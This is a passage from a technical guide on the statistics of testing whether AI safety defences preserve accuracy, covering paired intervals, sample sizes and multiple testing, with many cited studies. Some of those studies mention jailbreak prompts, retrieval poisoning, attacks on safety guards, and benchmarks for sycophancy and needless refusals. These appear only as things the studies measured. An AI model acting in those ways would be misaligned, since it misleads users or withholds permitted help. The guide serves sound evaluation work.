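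The same study shows how much pairing can matter. Kadadekar replaced the draft model with one trained to prefer harmful answers, and all 4,006 outputs stayed byte-identical. The larger model refused 79% of the 100 harmful prompts in the test set with either draft model. The paired score interval for the difference is ±2.6 points, while an interval computed from the totals alone would be ±9.5 points. The code published with the study accepts only totals as input.

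One of the reported passes can't be right by either method. After a change in number format, a score on 120 jailbreak prompts rose from 40.8% to 43.5%, and the study reports this as equivalent within ±3 points. A gain of 2.7 points could pass only if the standard error were below 0.18 points, but with 120 prompts the smallest possible standard error for that gain is about 1.5 points.

Tango tested the score method on simulated data with a margin of 10 points. In the hardest case, the new treatment was worse by exactly the margin and never succeeded where the old one failed. With 30 pairs, the simple formula wrongly passed the new treatment 18.7% of the time, and the score method did so 4.4% of the time. With 80 pairs, the figures were 8.7% and 3.6%. The expected number of losses, meaning pairs where only the old treatment succeeded, matters more here than the small sample size. It was three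 with 30 pairs. A filter that can only block answers and lowers accuracy by 1 point would also have three expected losses on 300 questions.

Jun-mo Nam had published the same test in 1997, and *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standard. In 2002, Jen-pei Liu and colleagues calculated the exact error rates of both approaches and also found that the score method controlled false passes better.

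### Bootstrap and exact methods

A bootstrap estimates the error by resampling. The developer draws 2,000 questions at random from the original 2,000, allowing repeats and keeping both systems' results for each question together. The developer calculates Δ for the new sample, then repeats the draw and the calculation perhaps 10,000 times. The 90% interval spans the middle 90% of these values.

The table compares the methods on three sets of results.

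| Method | 2,000 questions, 70 losses, 54 gains | 200 questions, 1 loss, no gains | 200 questions, no changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple paired formula | −1.72 to +0.12 | −1.32 to +0.32 | 0 to 0 |
| Bootstrap | about −1.7 to +0.1 | −1.5 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Score method | −1.73 to +0.12 | −2.21 to +0.84 | −1.33 to +1.33 |

With 124 discordant questions, the choice of method makes little difference. With only one, the comparison fails the filter at ±2 under the score method but passes under the other two. The bootstrap doesn't help because it resamples only the observed results, so it can never produce a loss from a sample that has none.

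Exact methods avoid the normal approximation, but they are harder to use for equivalence testing than for McNemar's test. If a defence does not change accuracy, a discordant question is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. But if the defence lowers accuracy by 2 points, the probability of a loss depends on the true discordance rate, and is 66% when that rate is 6.2% and 60% when it is 10%. An exact equivalence test therefore requires computing the p-value for every possible rate and reporting the largest.

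A common shortcut treats the observed number of discordant questions as fixed, which can give a badly misleading interval. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) used it to evaluate a guard that learns which tool calls are invalid and blocks them. With Claude Haiku 3, an agent completed 3 of 15 tasks without the guard and 1 of 15 with it. The paper's 95% interval for the change is −13 to +9 points. The lower end equals the observed loss because two discordant tasks cannot produce a loss of more than 2 in 15. The score interval is −38 to +10 points.

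The score method is the best default when answers are simply right or wrong and the questions are independent, because it takes no extra work and agrees with the simple formula in large samples. The guide *paired contrasts* describes how to run it with any margin in the R package ratesci. A bootstrap is better for partial credit, weighted averages or grouped questions, as long as there are many discordant questions.

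All of these methods need both results for each question, which is a problem if an agent times out in one of the two runs. Hengelbrock and colleagues developed a regression method that also uses incomplete pairs. It assumes that whether a result is missing is unrelated to whether the agent would have succeeded. Timeouts usually violate that assumption, because hard tasks take longer. Scoring a timeout as a failure is simpler and closer to what the user experiences.

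### Questions that share a passage or conversation

The standard error also depends on what counts as one independent observation. Suppose the 2,000 questions in the running example had come from 400 passages, with five questions about each. If the filter cuts a paragraph from one passage, it may remove the answers to several questions. Those losses have a single cause, but the formulas above treat them as independent.

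Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a standard error that allows for such groups, or clusters. For accuracy, we score each question −1, 0 or +1 as before, add up the scores within each passage, and subtract Δ times the number of questions in that passage. We then square the result for each passage, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the total number of questions. If every passage has only one question, this gives the simple paired formula again.

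If the changes for two questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, where 4 is the number of other questions about the passage. The standard error rises from 0.56 to 0.83 points, and the 90% interval becomes −2.2 to +0.6. The filter then fails at ±2, as it would with any correlation above about 0.18.

A bootstrap can also handle this if the developer resamples whole passages instead of individual questions, keeping each passage's questions and both systems' results together.

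Hong and colleagues simulated the effect of ignoring clusters, using 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 observations. When all observations in a cluster were strongly correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the clusters often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. In one case the reported standard error was 0.6 points, while the true standard error was 5.0. Intervals that accounted for clusters contained the true value 91% to 95% of the time in the same simulations.

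The correction needs a reasonable number of clusters, and in some simulations it slightly underestimated the error even with 50. Bhowmik's five conversations are too few for either the formula or a bootstrap to estimate how much conversations differ.

*Stateful CARS* is a good example of how to handle a small set of tasks. Shihab and colleagues ran six variants of their experiment on the same 15 customer-service tasks, for 90 paired runs. They set a non-inferiority margin of 10 points in advance and resampled tasks instead of runs. The average change in success was zero, with an interval from −8.9 to +10.0 points.

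Treating the 90 runs as independent gave an interval of −8.9 to +8.9, only slightly narrower than the one from resampling whole tasks. This suggests that most of the changes were noise between runs. If the guard had reliably broken some tasks and fixed others, resampling whole tasks would have widened the interval much more.

The pooled result technically passes, because its lower limit of −8.9 is above −10. Shihab et al. nevertheless concluded that 15 tasks could not establish non-inferiority, and I think they were right. Four of the six variants failed individually because their intervals were too wide, and two variants of the same Haiku setup moved by 13.3 points in opposite directions. A single task changes a variant's accuracy by 6.7 points, so passing by 1.1 points is weak evidence. Shihab et al. estimate that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

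### Repeated runs of the same questions

Averaging several runs of a benchmark reduces the noise between runs but doesn't add questions. With k runs of each system,

standard error of Δ = √((variance between questions + variance between runs / k) / n)

The variance between questions measures how much the defence's real effect differs from one question to another, and more runs don't reduce it. If it makes up half of the total variance in the running example, three runs would lower the standard error from 0.56 to 0.45 points, and no number of runs could lower it below 0.39. A developer who counted three runs of 2,000 questions as 6,000 questions would wrongly report 0.32.

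Kadadekar's study, for example, reports a refusal rate of 83.9% on 700 responses in a separate run with a 70-billion-parameter model, with a 95% interval from 80.9% to 86.4%. The 700 responses came from 100 prompts, each run under seven settings that hardly changed the refusal rate. With 100 independent prompts, the interval would be about 75% to 90%.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) made the opposite choice and reduced thousands of results to three. They tested whether encouraging language models to reason for longer helps them solve puzzles that require many exact steps. On the harder puzzles, GPT-4o solved 28.3% with the ordinary prompt and 29.1% with encouragement. They ran each condition three times and applied TOST to the three averages, with bounds of ±5 points, and the test supported equivalence.

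Because all three runs used the same puzzles, this test gives little evidence about other puzzles. At temperature zero, the runs differed only through small irregularities in the computation, so the spread between their averages measures how reproducible the score is on these puzzles. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent samples and call the equivalence result "suggestive".

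A bootstrap wouldn't have helped either, because three values can form only ten different samples. The lowest value is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 resamples, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% a 95% interval cuts off at the bottom, so the interval will always start at the lowest of the three values.

The experiment had 5,000 puzzles per condition, enough for a much better test. But Guo and his co-authors could not run a paired test because they had not linked each puzzle's results under the two prompts. If a tenth of the puzzles had changed result, the 90% interval from a single pair of runs would have extended only about 0.7 points either side of Δ. Developers can avoid this problem by saving a question identifier with every answer.

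### Variation between training runs

Safety training adds another source of variation. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The same recipe with a different seed produces a different model, which may lose more or less accuracy.

Testing one trained model on many questions supports a claim about that model. That claim is enough for a developer who will deploy that exact model. Hong and colleagues state that their method treats the trained model as fixed. A paper claiming that a training method preserves accuracy needs several training runs, even if it tests one model on 100,000 more questions.

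Suppose a researcher trains five models with the same recipe and finds accuracy changes of −0.2, −1.4, −0.6, −2.1 and −0.7 points. The average is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the standard error of the average is 0.34. With only five values, the 90% interval uses a multiplier of 2.13 instead of 1.645 and runs from −1.7 to −0.3. This interval lies within ±2 points, so the recipe's average change passes at that margin.

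Individual models can still fail. One of the five lost 2.1 points. A 90% prediction interval for one more training run goes from −2.8 to +0.8. A developer who plans to retrain the model every month should care more about this interval than the average.

Each claim needs a different kind of repetition:

| Claim | What the test has to repeat |
|---|---|
| The score is reproducible on these questions | Runs |
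| This model keeps its accuracy on questions of this kind | Questions, or passages if questions share them |
| This training method preserves accuracy on average | Training runs and questions |
| The next model trained this way will keep its accuracy | Training runs and questions, with a prediction interval |

The five models in the example all answered the same questions, so the spread between them doesn't measure how Δ would change with other questions. An interval for the last two claims has to account for variation across both training runs and questions. One way is to resample both in the same bootstrap, though with five training runs the result will be rough.

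## How many test questions are needed

A defence passes an equivalence test only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy fits inside the bounds, so the developer needs enough questions to make the interval narrow. The number needed depends on the margin, the discordance rate, the power the developer wants and the defence's true effect, which nobody knows in advance.

### If the defence changes nothing

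If the true change is zero, the observed Δ varies around zero with a standard error (SE) of √(discordance rate / n). The defence passes if Δ is more than 1.645 standard errors inside both bounds, which means Δ must be less than m − 1.645 × SE from zero.

A harmless defence can fail because chance pushes Δ too far down or too far up. Power of 80% means accepting a 20% risk of failing, called β, and this risk has to cover both directions. Each side therefore gets half of β, or 10%. A normally distributed quantity is more than 1.282 standard deviations above its mean 10% of the time, so the developer needs

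m − 1.645 × SE = 1.282 × SE

The margin must therefore be 2.93 standard errors, which means the standard error can be at most about a third of the margin. Solving for n gives

n = discordance rate × (z for 1−α + z for 1−β/2)² / m²

Here α is the significance level of each test, and z for a probability is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with that probability. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the corresponding formula for comparing the averages of two groups. With 14% discordance, bounds of ±2 points and 80% power,

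n = 0.14 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 3,000

Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of questions:

| Margin | 6.2% discordance (the filter example) | 14% discordance |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 590 | 1,330 |
| ±2 points | 1,330 | 3,000 |
| ±1 point | 5,310 | 12,000 |
| ±0.5 points | 21,200 | 48,000 |

The 2,000 questions were enough to test the filter with a margin of ±2 points, because a filter that had no effect on accuracy would have a 95% chance of passing. With a margin of ±1 point, that chance was only 12%, so the filter was very likely to fail, as it did, even if it had no effect.

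Julious (2004), in *Tutorial in Biostatistics*, treats 90% power as standard for clinical trials and 80% as the minimum, though many researchers plan for 80%. For an ordinary difference test, lowering power from 90% to 80% doubles the risk of missing a real difference, from 10% to 20%, and reduces the sample size by only 25%. For TOST with no true change, the reduction is about 21%.

A developer who wants to show equivalence on several benchmarks needs more power on each. For an 80% chance of passing six independent tests, each test needs about 96% power. With 14% discordance and an equivalence margin of ±2 points, that takes about 4,900 questions per benchmark.

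### If the defence has a small effect

Most defences probably change accuracy a little. Flight and Julious (2016), in *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, calculate the power of an equivalence test from two terms, one for each bound. As long as the interval is shorter than the distance between the bounds, a result can't fail both tests, so the two risks of failure add up:

power = 1 − (chance of failing the loss test) − (chance of failing the gain test)

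When the true change is not zero, no simple formula gives n, so software tries larger and larger values until the power is high enough. There is a good shortcut, though. With a true loss of 0.5 points and bounds of ±2, the loss bound is 1.5 points away and the gain bound 2.5. Almost all failures happen at the nearer bound, so nearly the whole 20% risk belongs there, and z for 80% (0.842) replaces z for 90%:

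n ≈ 0.14 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.015² ≈ 3,850

Counting the few failures at the gain bound raises this to about 3,900. The requirement climbs steeply as the true loss approaches the margin. These figures are for 14% discordance and 80% power:

| True change | Equivalence within ±2 points | Non-inferiority with a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.5 | 3,900 | 1,400 |
| None | 3,000 | 2,200 |
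| Loss of 0.5 | 3,900 | 3,850 |
| Loss of 1.0 | 8,650 | 8,650 |
| Loss of 1.5 | 34,600 | 34,600 |

If the true loss is 2 points, no number of questions is enough, because the test is designed to pass such a defence at most 5% of the time.

A developer who assumes the defence won't change accuracy when choosing the number of questions is being optimistic. With 3,000 questions and a true loss of 0.5 points, the power is 69%. If the filter's true loss were the 0.8 points observed, showing equivalence within ±1 point would take about 96,000 questions.

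### Discordance rates from compressed models

To use these formulas, the developer needs a discordance rate. Published rates for safety defences are scarce, but there are many for compressed models, mostly quantized ones like those that Kübler and colleagues tested. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 paired comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The statistical problem is the same, but the discordance rates may not carry over to safety defences.

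The comparisons come from public records of individual answers by models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Of the comparisons, 1,398 involve models from around 2023 that volunteers compressed, and 309 involve versions of Llama 3.1 compressed by Neural Magic, now part of Red Hat.

Singh also calculates how many questions each benchmark needs for equivalence within ±2 points, but the formula uses z for 1−β where a two-sided verdict needs z for 1−β/2. For MMLU, with a median discordance rate of 14%, this gives

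0.14 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.02² ≈ 2,164 questions

With 2,164 questions, the standard error is 0.80 points, and a defence passes only if Δ is between −0.68 and +0.68. If the defence has no effect on accuracy, Δ falls below that range 20% of the time and above it another 20%, so the power is 60%. Reaching the intended 80% takes about 3,000 questions, or 39% more. 2,164 questions are enough for 80% power in a one-sided non-inferiority test, where a defence fails only if Δ is too low.

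The table gives the original and corrected figures for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Singh's figure | Needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 4.4% | 681 | 940 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 4.5% | 695 | 960 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 |
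| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 7.9% | 1,218 | 1,690 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 |

The correction also reverses the paper's remark that detecting a 2-point difference takes more questions than ruling one out. At 14% discordance, a difference test with 80% power needs about 2,750 questions, which is more than the uncorrected figure of 2,164 for the equivalence test but fewer than the corrected figure of 3,000. The corrected result agrees with Lakens, who notes that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than difference tests.

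Singh stresses that the number of questions a benchmark needs depends on discordance, not difficulty. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions, because its discordance rate is 4.8% and MMLU's is 14%. This follows from the formula, but the two rates come from different models. MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande account for all 1,398 comparisons from the 2023 models, so the GPQA rate must come from Llama 3.1. Some of the gap may therefore reflect better compression. The benchmark also matters, since HellaSwag's rate was only 4.5% among the older models.

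Rates also vary widely within a benchmark. The middle half of the MMLU comparisons had rates from 9.3% to 25.9%, which correspond to 2,000 to 5,500 questions.

### Neither equivalent nor different

Most of the 1,707 comparisons were inconclusive. Only 121 (7%) passed an equivalence test at ±2 points, while 390 (23%) showed a significant difference, including 11 that also passed the equivalence test. The remaining 1,207 (71%) did neither. For the newer Llama models, 17% passed, 6% differed significantly and 78% did neither.

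The large inconclusive group is less worrying given that 1,311 of the comparisons cover only one MMLU subject each. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, or about 246 per subject. With 14% discordance, a 90% interval on 246 questions extends 3.9 points on either side of Δ, so a comparison on a typical subject could not pass at a margin of ±2 points. The full MMLU has enough questions even for a margin of ±1 point.

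In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these some answers had switched between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed counting such "flips" because similar accuracies can hide them. In the most extreme case, on 198 geography questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. McNemar's test gives p = 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference, yet the 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −6.9 to +6.9 percentage points.

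### An audit of published claims

Singh also examined 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. One was excluded because the sentence recorded for it was not in the source. None of the remaining 16 sources set a margin in advance. Ten supported the claim only with words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured afterwards. None released question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

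Five of the claims had too little usable information to judge whether the test was large enough. For the other 11, Singh applied a 2-point margin and used discordance rates from the 1,707 comparisons. Ten of these had enough questions, usually several times the requirement, and still do with the corrected formula. Their missing margin is a bigger problem than their sample size.

The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method, which used 1,838 questions when 2,010 were required. Singh calls this case uncertain because a lower but plausible discordance rate would reduce the requirement to 1,364. The corrected formula raises the two requirements to about 2,780 and 1,890, so the test was slightly too small even at the lower rate, though this doesn't mean that GPTQ damaged the models.

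The audit had earlier counted five undersized claims because it treated the largest accuracy change reported in each source as that source's margin. Singh withdrew this count because a measured change is not a limit agreed in advance. The paper recommends that developers declare a margin, run the paired test, report discordance next to Δ, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the individual results. These recommendations apply equally well to safety defences.

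### Errors that more questions do not reduce

The formulas account only for random variation in the choice of test questions. Singh compared two compression methods that each use a small sample of text to adjust the model. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on which text was randomly sampled. On MMLU, the choice of text changed accuracy 1.6 to 5.9 times as much as the choice of questions did, so adding questions would have helped little. The results of safety training can similarly vary with the random seed.

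Scoring can cause even larger errors. Changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from one model's output moved its accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the developer scores the defended and undefended systems with different rules, adding questions makes the estimate of Δ more precise but does not correct the error.

A similar problem arises when language models grade the answers. A judge may consistently favour one system, for example because of that system's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) mathematically separates this error from the others and shows that only more judges can reduce it.

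### When a benchmark is too small to pass

An evaluation can be too small to establish equivalence whatever Δ turns out to be, and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, is an example. It has 198 questions. At GPQA's median discordance rate of 4.8%, the 90% interval extends

1.645 × √(0.048 / 198) = 0.026, or 2.6 points

either side of Δ. Even if losses and gains were exactly equal, this interval would not fit inside ±2 points. The defence could pass only if the sample happened to contain far fewer discordant questions than expected. With the score method, it would need none at all, or one loss and one gain, which would happen less than once in 500 attempts. At this rate the interval for a Δ of zero starts to fit at about 325 questions, and 80% power takes about 1,030.

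Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, call this the "no power" scenario. They examined whether medical AI models work equally well for different groups of patients, and required the ratio between the groups' results to be between 0.80 and 1.25. In one lung cancer dataset of 1,465 patients, only 6.1% had Asian ancestry, and the test had little or no power for several measures.

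The calculations also show that a relative margin on errors can require a very large sample. When a model caught 75% of cases, showing equivalence for that share required about 1,200 patients. Showing equivalence for the 25% that it missed required about 11,100, even though each share determines the other. The second number is larger because a given ratio allows a much smaller change in percentage points when the starting share is small.

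Agent benchmarks are often even smaller. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle questions of authorization, compares systems on 45 scenarios. Its difference test can reliably detect only effects of about 18.5 points or more when 10 scenarios are discordant, and 42.4 points or more when all 45 are. *SudoBench* nevertheless treats a small observed difference in highly discordant comparisons as a sign of a small or absent effect. This does not follow, because with 45 discordant scenarios the 90% interval extends almost 25 points either side of Δ.

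A developer with a fixed number of questions can turn the formula round to find the smallest margin that gives 80% power:

m = 2.93 × √(discordance rate / n)

For example, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two methods of answering questions about videos. The two methods differed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest equivalence margin is 8.7 percentage points. If they had differed on only 10, it would have been 4.6 percentage points.

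A developer whose benchmark is too small for the chosen margin has three honest options:

- **Add questions.** They should be of the same kind, since easy questions that both systems always get right shrink Δ as well as its error. Running each question several times also helps, and the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) takes this into account. If half the variance comes from noise between runs, three runs of each system cut the requirement from 3,000 questions to 2,000. They would still leave GPQA Diamond just short, with an interval extending 2.1 points either side.
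- **Use a wider bound, justified before the test.** For GPQA Diamond it would have to be about ±4.6 points. Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no other basis for a bound can use the smallest effect that their resources allow them to test. For a safety defence, this would be another margin set by the budget.
- **Report the interval without a verdict.** If the defence lost five right answers and gained four, the developer could write: "Accuracy changed by −0.5 points (90% interval −3.0 to +2.0). The test was too small to establish equivalence within ±2 points."

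*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) introduces a free online calculator for equivalence tests. The calculator's paired test works for accuracy if the developer enters −1, 0 or +1 for each question and there are plenty of discordant questions.

### Measuring discordance in a pilot

The developer should measure the discordance rate in a small pilot run with the defence itself, because two defences that lower accuracy equally can need very different numbers of questions.

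Suppose two defences each lower accuracy by 0.5 points, and the developer wants to rule out a loss of 2 points. The first is an output filter, which the developer applies to saved answers from the undefended system. It can only turn right answers wrong, so its discordance rate is also 0.5%. With 400 questions, it has an 86% chance of passing, according to an exact calculation. The simple formula, which gives about 140 questions, is unreliable when so few questions are discordant. The second defence is safety training that changes 14% of results, in either direction, and it needs about 3,850 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

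Julious advises taking the variance from an earlier study with a similar design, population and analysis. For a defence, the pilot should use the same model, kind of questions, scoring rule and method of generating answers as the main test. If the main test generates new answers for both systems, the pilot must too, because rerunning even an unchanged model produces some discordant questions.

A very small pilot can give a misleading estimate of how many questions are needed. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of AI agents that make clinical decisions, estimated a discordance rate of 13.6% from four patient cases and 8.7% from sixteen. An equivalence test with a margin of ±2 points would need about 2,900 questions at the first rate and 1,900 at the second.

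If 30 of 500 pilot questions give discordant results, the estimated discordance rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 4.2% to 8.4%. With an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points, the main test would need between 900 and 1,800 questions if the defence does not change accuracy. A cautious developer would plan for 1,800, and for more if a small loss of accuracy is likely.

The developer should set the margin before the pilot and use the pilot only to estimate the discordance rate. Julious suggests re-estimating the variance during the study if the first estimate is poor. For most defences, a colleague can count the discordant questions partway through without revealing whether they are losses or gains. This doesn't work for a filter that can only block answers, because every discordant question is then a loss.

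## What equivalence tests have shown about defences and safety-relevant changes

Developers usually test a defence on several benchmarks, because a defence can lower accuracy on one kind of task without affecting it on another. They then have to draw one conclusion from the results. The studies that have done this combine results in different ways, and some tested changes other than safety defences.

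### Combining several benchmarks

The strictest claim is that accuracy is unchanged on every benchmark. This claim needs no correction for multiple testing, by the intersection-union argument, but a harmless defence can fail the overall test because of chance variation on a single benchmark. The result therefore often depends on the smallest or noisiest benchmark.

A developer may instead want to claim each pass separately, for example "equivalent on maths and coding, not shown on science". Each test then has its own risk of a false pass. If a defence lowered accuracy by exactly the margin on six independent benchmarks, at least one of the six tests would pass at the 5% level about 26% of the time.

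The Holm correction keeps that risk at 5% or less. The developer sorts the p-values of k tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on up to 0.05. The first p-value above its threshold fails, and every larger one fails with it. An invented example with four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | TOST p | Holm threshold | Separate claim |
|---|---|---|---|
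| Maths | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Equivalent |
| Coding | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Equivalent |
| Science | 0.030 | 0.025 | Not shown |
| Translation | 0.040 | 0.05 | Not shown, because science failed |

All four p-values are below 0.05, so a developer who had planned only the joint claim could declare equivalence on all four benchmarks. This stronger claim is easier to make because the developer would have claimed nothing if one benchmark had failed, while a developer making separate claims would still have reported the passes. The developer therefore has to choose the kind of claim before seeing the results.

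Claiming equivalence on each benchmark separately also requires more data. With six benchmarks, the strictest Holm threshold is 0.0083. If the defence changes nothing, showing equivalence at that threshold with 80% power takes about 58% more questions than at 0.05.

The correction must cover every test the developer ran, including unreported ones. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a preregistered study of a question-answering system, warns that researchers who test many configurations and pick which result to publish can make nearly any defence seem to work.

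Another option is to test only the average across benchmarks. This uses all the questions, so the confidence interval is narrow, but the average can mask a large drop on one benchmark. If a defence lowers accuracy by 6 points on one of five equally weighted benchmarks and doesn't change the others, the average falls by only 1.2 points, and the defence could pass with a margin of ±2 points.

### An average that passed

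*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found this problem in a large experiment on agent scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that organises its work, for example by splitting a task among several model calls. The statistical problem is the same as for safety defences, although scaffolds are not defences and the experiment measured a safety score instead of benign accuracy.

In Gringras's study, six models answered questions directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Gringras preregistered equivalence bounds of ±2 percentage points, where a 2-point loss would mean one more bad answer in every 50.

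Averaged over models and benchmarks, the ReAct scaffold, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, as did a multi-agent scaffold. Both drops were statistically significant but small enough to pass the equivalence test. With about 15,000 answers per configuration, the experiment could detect changes well inside its equivalence margin. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate model calls and merges the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), which is clearly more than the margin.

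Some individual changes were much larger than the averages. The multi-agent scaffold passed the equivalence test overall, but its score on BBQ, the bias benchmark, fell by 7.55 points. Only 4 of 12 separate comparisons established equivalence. Not all of the other eight results are evidence of a change larger than 2 points, because each separate comparison uses fewer answers and so has a wider confidence interval.

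Scaffold effects varied even more across models than across benchmarks. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging the two gives a gain of 1 point, which hides both changes. A developer who deploys one model with one scaffold learns little from an average over six models, and Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately.

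The study has some weaknesses. Gringras added the sycophancy benchmark after the original registration because the registered questions turned out not to test sycophancy. Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, also helped build the evaluation software.

### One kind of training, three verdicts

Testing each task separately can show which ones a change harms. Yuan (2026) did this in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Developers also use preference training to make models safer, but Yuan's pairs concerned writing style and the choice of software tools. The results therefore show how preference training can affect other abilities, without measuring any safety defence.

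Yuan trained a model with 4 billion parameters eight times, with a different random seed each time. Each trained model then did three tasks about company filings, with 160 questions per task:

- **Extraction:** find a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date in a passage.
- **JSON:** write a tool call in JSON, a structured data format.
- **Router:** assign a request to one of five categories.

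Yuan set the bounds at ±5 points, or 8 of 160 questions, before the main run, and describes this margin as a personal judgement. For a task to pass, the 90% intervals across training runs and across questions both had to fit inside the bounds, and at least seven of the eight models had to change by no more than 5 points.

| Task | Accuracy before | Δ (points) | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Models within ±5 | Result |
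|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 | Equivalent |
| JSON | 98.75% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | Equivalence not shown |
| Router | 93.75% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | Not equivalent |

JSON would have passed if Yuan had computed only the interval across runs. The eight models had 45 losses in total and no gains. The losses fell on only 17 questions, five of which accounted for 28 losses. Since the models tended to fail on the same questions, their accuracies were similar and the interval across runs was narrow. Another set of 160 questions could contain more or fewer of these vulnerable ones, so the interval across questions was wider and reached −5.31.

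It missed the bound by 0.31 points, or half a question, so the data don't establish whether the loss exceeds 5 points. Both intervals lie well below zero, so the data do show a loss.

The condition on individual models was also close. One model lost 6.25 points and another lost exactly 5. The plan did not specify whether exactly 5 counted as inside, and Yuan decided that it did. This did not affect the result, but a developer should settle such details in advance.

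Neither interval covers both sources of variation. Adding the two variances gives a rough combined interval of about −2.4 to +1.3 points for extraction. This is still well inside the ±5 point margin, so extraction still passes.

Yuan's main planned claim was that all three tasks would pass, which required no correction for multiple tests. Router failed, so the claim could not be made, and the study reported each task separately. Claiming equivalence for extraction alone does require a correction for three tests. Extraction would still pass after that correction, because the interval across runs implies a p-value below 0.001 and Holm's strictest threshold is 0.017.

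The router models often chose the wrong category, and some invented categories, such as one for total revenues in a particular quarter. Their final accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%, so the loss depended heavily on the random seed. The preference pairs covered neither this task nor extraction, so missing coverage alone does not explain the loss. A developer who tested only extraction would have reported that the training preserved accuracy.

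Two of the eight training runs repeated pilot runs whose results Yuan had already seen. The dates on the registered plan come from Yuan's own records, and the files became public only in October 2026, so outsiders can't verify that the plan came first. This hardly matters for router, which would not have passed the equivalence test under any plausible bounds.

### How a scoring rule can create a loss

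With a stricter scoring rule, Yuan would have reported a collapse on extraction as well. Partway through training, the models began to write section numbers differently, for example "Item 1" where the answer key had "1". Average accuracy was 61.6% when scoring required an exact match and 98.8% when it ignored this difference. In one model, 69 of the 72 apparent errors came from the format.

The habit had mostly faded by the end of training, but about 9% of the final extraction answers still differed from the key only in form. If the original model's answers rarely differed in this way, the task would probably have failed the equivalence test at ±5 points under exact matching. Yuan set the more lenient rule before the main run, which avoided the charge of choosing it afterwards.

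Whether the more lenient scoring rule is appropriate depends on who uses the answers. A person reads "Item 1" and "1" as the same thing, but for software that looks up the section by its exact name, the change of format would be a real loss because the lookup may fail.

Scoring mattered just as much in the scaffold study, where Gringras had a language model judge whether answers were refusals. A simple keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

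The question format also caused part of the loss from map-reduce. When that scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the separate model calls received an open question. In another experiment, Gringras gave models the same items in both formats. Scores in the open format were 4.8 points higher for bias and 19.6 higher for sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on MMLU's general-knowledge questions. The two formats used different scoring methods, so these gaps do not isolate a change in the models' behaviour. A defence that rewrites or shortens prompts could change measured accuracy in the same way, so a developer should check some of the altered prompts before blaming the model.

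### Small observed changes with wide intervals

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, retrained a guard model as a defence against one kind of attack, then tested whether it had become worse at judging ordinary content. The result was inconclusive. A guard can get worse by missing more harmful requests or by raising more false alarms on harmless ones.

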